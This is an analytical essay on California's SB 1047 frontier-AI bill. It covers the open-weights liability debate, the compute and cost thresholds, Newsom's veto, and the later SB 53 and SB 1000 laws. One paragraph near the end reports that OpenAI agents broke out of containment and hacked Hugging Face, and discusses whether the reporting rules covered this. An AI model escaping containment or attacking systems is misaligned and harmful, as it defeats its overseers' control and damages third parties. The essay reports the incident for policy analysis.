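On August 7, Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener that the bill would hold the original developer "liable for a party misusing their technology downstream" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that developers would naturally respond by no longer releasing open models. She allowed that the risks might justify this but thought the evidence suggested otherwise. She cited a July report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, that advised against restricting open weights for the time being.

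Wiener replied four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He corrected her account of the shutdown rule but did not directly address downstream liability. He wrote that developers had to test for catastrophic capabilities and take "reasonable steps to mitigate them" if they found any. This answer does not help a company whose available safeguards would all fail once someone fine-tuned the model.

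Lofgren and other California Democrats repeated her claim in a letter to Newsom on August 15, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig answered it in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024). He wrote that the bill did not make developers liable simply because someone misused a model. It required them to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks, a duty that everyone else already has and that a software licence can't remove. He was right about the text, and Lofgren had left out the need to show fault. But the fault could lie in releasing the weights at all, and a developer could then be liable for what a stranger did with them. Lofgren did not change her mind and welcomed the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

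Lessig also argued that the bill would make open models more attractive to build on. A company that uses a dangerous model in its product may itself be sued, he reasoned, so it should value a model with the equivalent of a circuit breaker. This argument is unconvincing for downloaded weights because, as Lessig pointed out, the shutdown duty covered only models that the developer controlled. He could have made a better case by citing the redacted safety protocols and audit reports that developers would have had to publish, which a startup could have read before choosing a model.

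Some supporters accepted that the bill might prevent certain releases. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," Mowshowitz said, in a remark quoted by Lee. This is hard to dispute if a release would create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. But companies would have had to judge this in advance, and Lee expected cautious lawyers to advise against releases that a court might later have found acceptable.

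Lee also asked whether a developer could defend itself by pointing to its model's benefits. He noted that truck manufacturers don't have to certify that nobody will turn their trucks into bombs. A model that someone uses in a cyberattack may also help many others defend against attacks. The bill's list of considerations did not mention benefits, but it did not stop courts from weighing them against dangers, as they generally can in negligence cases. The sponsors' summary defined an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person "would not find reasonable", which gave little legal guidance.

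Brooks expected that only a jury at trial would settle such questions. Developers could have faced penalties for violations from January 2026, a year before the state's first guidance was due.

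## Which models were covered, the veto and the law that followed

Many critics said SB 1047 would burden startups, universities and small open-source projects as well as the largest companies. In their August 8 letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face predicted that models from startups and universities would soon cross the bill's computing threshold. How likely this was depends on the definition of a covered model, which legislators had narrowed two months earlier.

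### How the threshold moved

The version that the Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model trained with fewer if the developer had used enough computing to expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a 10^26-operation model from 2024. This second test was a risk for small developers because training methods improve, so reaching a given level of performance takes less computing each year. If a university team in 2027 could match such a model with a tenth of the operations, the bill would have regulated the team, however small its budget.

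In June the Assembly dropped the performance test and added a cost threshold, so the bill now covered only models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. In its analysis that month, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

Only computing counted towards the $100 million, so a startup's spending on salaries could not bring its model under the bill. The enrolled text required developers to value that computing at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. A university with free time on a public supercomputer would therefore have had to count that time at commercial rates.

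At Timothy Lee's rough 2024 price of about $1 for every 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations would have cost about $100 million, so a model would have met both conditions at about the same point. If the price halved, 10^26 operations would cost only $50 million, and a developer would have to use 2 × 10^26 before the bill applied. The threshold was in effect the larger of 10^26 operations and the number $100 million would buy. To the extent that computing power grew because prices fell, the cost condition would have kept startups and universities out of the bill.

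West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported Wiener's defence that the spending thresholds would exempt most smaller startups. His claim was, if anything, too cautious, because a company that can spend $100 million on computing for one model is not small, even if it employs few people.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model of July 2024, was well outside the bill. Its 3.8 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $38 million at Lee's rate, so it met neither condition. The bill's lower threshold for fine-tuning applied only to fine-tuning covered models, so it would not have affected a startup that fine-tuned Llama. The Senate's text would have been harder for Meta to apply, because its lawyers would have had to judge whether an efficient model of that size performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, when the committee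 knew of no model trained with that many operations to compare it with.

From June onwards, the bill placed no developer duties on the small projects that critics worried about. Critics also feared that it would harm small users indirectly, by cutting off their access to large open models. In its late-August statement, Mozilla referred to startups, small businesses, researchers and academics "that utilize open-source AI", which describes users of models more than makers. Roll Call reported Mozilla's view that a California measure, evidently SB 1047, would probably have shut out groups building on open source, from Meta to nonprofits like Mozilla.

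A nonprofit could have been shut out in this way only if a company like Meta decided not to publish a covered model. Users would still have had Llama 3.1 and smaller models, but they would have gone without any gain in capability between the best open model below the threshold and the best one above it. That could matter a great deal to a university laboratory that studies the most capable models and can't afford to train one.

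### Mozilla's objection to the Board

In its statement, Mozilla criticised only one provision, the Board's oversight of computing thresholds. The criticism is correct only in that the bill did not expressly require the state to relax those thresholds as models proved harmless.

Section 11547.6 of the enrolled bill did, however, guide the Government Operations Agency in its yearly updates. The California Legislature stated what the new definition should achieve. It had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and to apply to models that "pose significant risk" of critical harm. The agency had to consider three things:

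- how much computing had gone into covered models that were reasonably likely to cause such harm
- the thresholds in similar federal rules
- the views of academics, industry, government and the open-source community

The stated purpose would have given Mozilla a good argument for relaxing a threshold. If years of testing showed that models just above 10^26 operations posed no significant risk, a threshold that covered them would have been hard to justify under the statute. The agency could have replied that the statute did not say the definition should apply *only* to risky models. The threshold would also have stayed at 10^26 if the agency missed its first deadline, and the Board could have rejected an increase as easily as a cut.

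Mozilla's prediction of harm to startups is harder to accept. Even if a hostile agency had cut the training threshold to 10^25 operations, that much computing cost about $10 million at 2024 prices, a tenth of the $100 million the bill required, so a startup's model would still not have been covered. The agency could not change the $100 million figure, which moved only with inflation. A company like Meta had more reason to worry, because its most expensive models could have remained regulated even after they proved harmless. Mozilla's objection therefore supports the fear about access to large open models much better than the fear that small developers would be regulated.

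### What Newsom gave as his reasons

On September 17, twelve days before the veto, Newsom spoke about the bill at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference. Fortune (2024) quotes him on its possible "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He was also thinking about California's economy. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024).

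*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention open source, open weights or the people who publish them, though the open-source campaign had clearly reached Newsom. His closest remark was a general warning against curtailing innovation.

His main objection was that the bill regulated models by cost and computing power instead of by the danger they posed. He thought this might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, while applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted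 that the state might have to act alone.

Newsom's reasons were awkward for the open-source groups, which had complained that the bill might reach small developers, because he objected that it did not cover small models. A law based on his reasoning, with no minimum size, could have covered a university's open-weight biology model that SB 1047 did not. Other opponents were closer to his position. Ng had long argued for regulating uses of AI, and Lofgren, in the statement House Science Committee Democrats published on the day of the veto, asked for a framework "based on empirical data". Unlike Newsom, though, she wanted to leave the matter to the federal government.

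Ng nevertheless told his readers "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. Many open-source advocates did get the veto they wanted, and the September remark makes it likely that their arguments had some influence. But they can't show that those arguments decided the outcome, and Newsom gave other reasons for his veto.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom set up an expert group to propose a better approach. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of its leaders. The group published its final report in June 2025 and recommended a policy of "trust, but verify", according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Wiener put many of its recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls the bill the first state law aimed specifically at the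 safety and transparency of frontier AI, the most advanced models.

The table compares SB 53, the new law, with SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. The text of SB 53 comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws.

| | SB 1047, enrolled text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, at any cost |
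| Who has the main duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Full shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | No duty |
| Release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Other people's modified copies | Testing and reasonable care | No specific duty |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent, with damages on top | $1 million per violation |
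| Who can change the thresholds | A state agency, with the Board's approval | The Legislature |

SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also summarise for the state the risks from using its models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

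The law treats publishing weights as an ordinary release. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software". The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, so a company does not have to secure weights it has already published. A large developer still has to describe the catastrophic risks of releasing its model, and an honest assessment would include what people might do by modifying it, but the law does not require the developer to prevent those modifications.

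A company could still bar itself from releasing some models. If it promises in its framework not to publish a model with certain dangerous capabilities, and publishes one anyway, the Attorney General can seek a penalty. The company can revise the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

SB 53 covers some developers that SB 1047 would not have. Suppose computing becomes cheap enough for a nonprofit coalition to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations for $40 million. SB 1047 would not have covered the coalition, but under SB 53 it is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short transparency report, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These duties are light, and the law's $1 million penalties apply only to large developers. Someone who fine-tunes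 another company's frontier model does not become a frontier developer unless they themselves use, or intend to use, enough computing to cross the threshold.

SB 53 addresses Mozilla's complaint about thresholds better, though not completely. Each year from 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions so that they apply to models and developers "at the frontier". As the frontier moves, this would tend to mean recommending a higher threshold. But only the Legislature can change the definitions, and it can ignore the department's advice.

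Hugging Face and Mozilla were much less prominent in this debate. In September 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress as opponents. CalChamber and two other trade groups opposed it unless amended. Neither Hugging Face nor Mozilla appears in the committee's summary, but their absence doesn't show whether they approved of the bill or just had less to object to.

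Hugging Face was later the victim in SB 53's most public test. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, and that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener thinks Newsom should have kept the original bill. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a covered model's unrequested behaviour "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". SB 53's threshold is higher, generally requiring injury, death or catastrophic harm, or else deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI could still have argued that the hack did not meet SB 1047's threshold.

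### Open models since the veto

A common way to estimate a model's training compute is to multiply its number of parameters (weights) by the number of tokens in its training data, and by six. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives the 3.8 × 10^25 operations mentioned above. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the estimate.

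Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, uses 32 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of SB 1047's threshold. Meta's figures for the much larger Llama 4 Behemoth, 288 billion active parameters and at least 30 trillion tokens, imply about 5 × 10^25 operations, roughly half the threshold. Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025 but did not publish its weights with those of the smaller Llama 4 models, and a chart in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* labels it a "preview".

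SB 1047 would not have covered these two models, but the same can't be assumed of every open-weight model of 2025 and 2026. The calculation works only if a developer publishes both numbers, and SB 53 does not require transparency reports to include either number or the total compute. The required disclosures are therefore not enough to determine which open models of 2026 passed 10^26 operations.

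They also do not show whether SB 53 has changed what companies release. The law gives a company little reason to keep weights private, since it requires the same documents whether or not the weights are released. Any decline in open releases could also have commercial causes, such as a company's wish to charge for access, so comparing the number of published models before and after the law would not isolate its effect. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

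### The 2026 letter on licences

In June 2026 Hugging Face and Mozilla objected to a different California law, the AI Transparency Act. It requires providers of generative AI to put hidden labels in the images, video and audio their systems produce. The two groups joined Microsoft's code-sharing site GitHub and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in a letter about SB 1000, a bill to amend the Act.

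The draft required providers to revoke a licence within 72 hours of learning that the licensee had modified the system so that it no longer complied, for instance by removing the labels. GitHub argued that open-source licences are meant to be permanent and irrevocable, because people need to know that code they build on will stay available. The coalition said the law already covered developers who modified and deployed AI systems. It proposed following the European Union's approach, under which telling downstream users about good practice would be enough.

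In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) rejected this argument on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software. He wrote that the widely used AI systems were not open source anyway, and that permissive licences let a distributor add terms. He added that the GPL, a licence that requires people to share their modified versions on the same terms, already ends when someone breaks it. If another legal obligation prevents a distributor from complying with the GPL, the distributor must stop distributing the software.

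Kühn showed that the licences could survive the clause. He was less convincing on whether the software would remain available, since he said distribution under the GPL might have to stop. On the other side, WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, told the bill's author that ending a licence was the only way to stop a licensee who had removed the labels. The draft did not require providers to look for violations, so a developer that published weights for anonymous download would rarely have had to act.

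SB 1000 became law on September 30, 2026 with a softer clause, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. A provider that knows of a violation by an identifiable licensee can now either end the licence or send the licensee a notice. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must tell the provider which it has done. If the licensee does neither or fails to reply, the provider must report it to the Attorney General. The coalition did not get the EU approach it had asked for, but a developer no longer has to revoke an open-source licence.

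The same law also removed the threshold that had limited the Act to systems with more than a million monthly users. The Act now applies, with a few exemptions, to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. That could include one person who publishes a small image model, which SB 1047 would not have covered. GitHub's summary of the coalition's letter did not mention this change.
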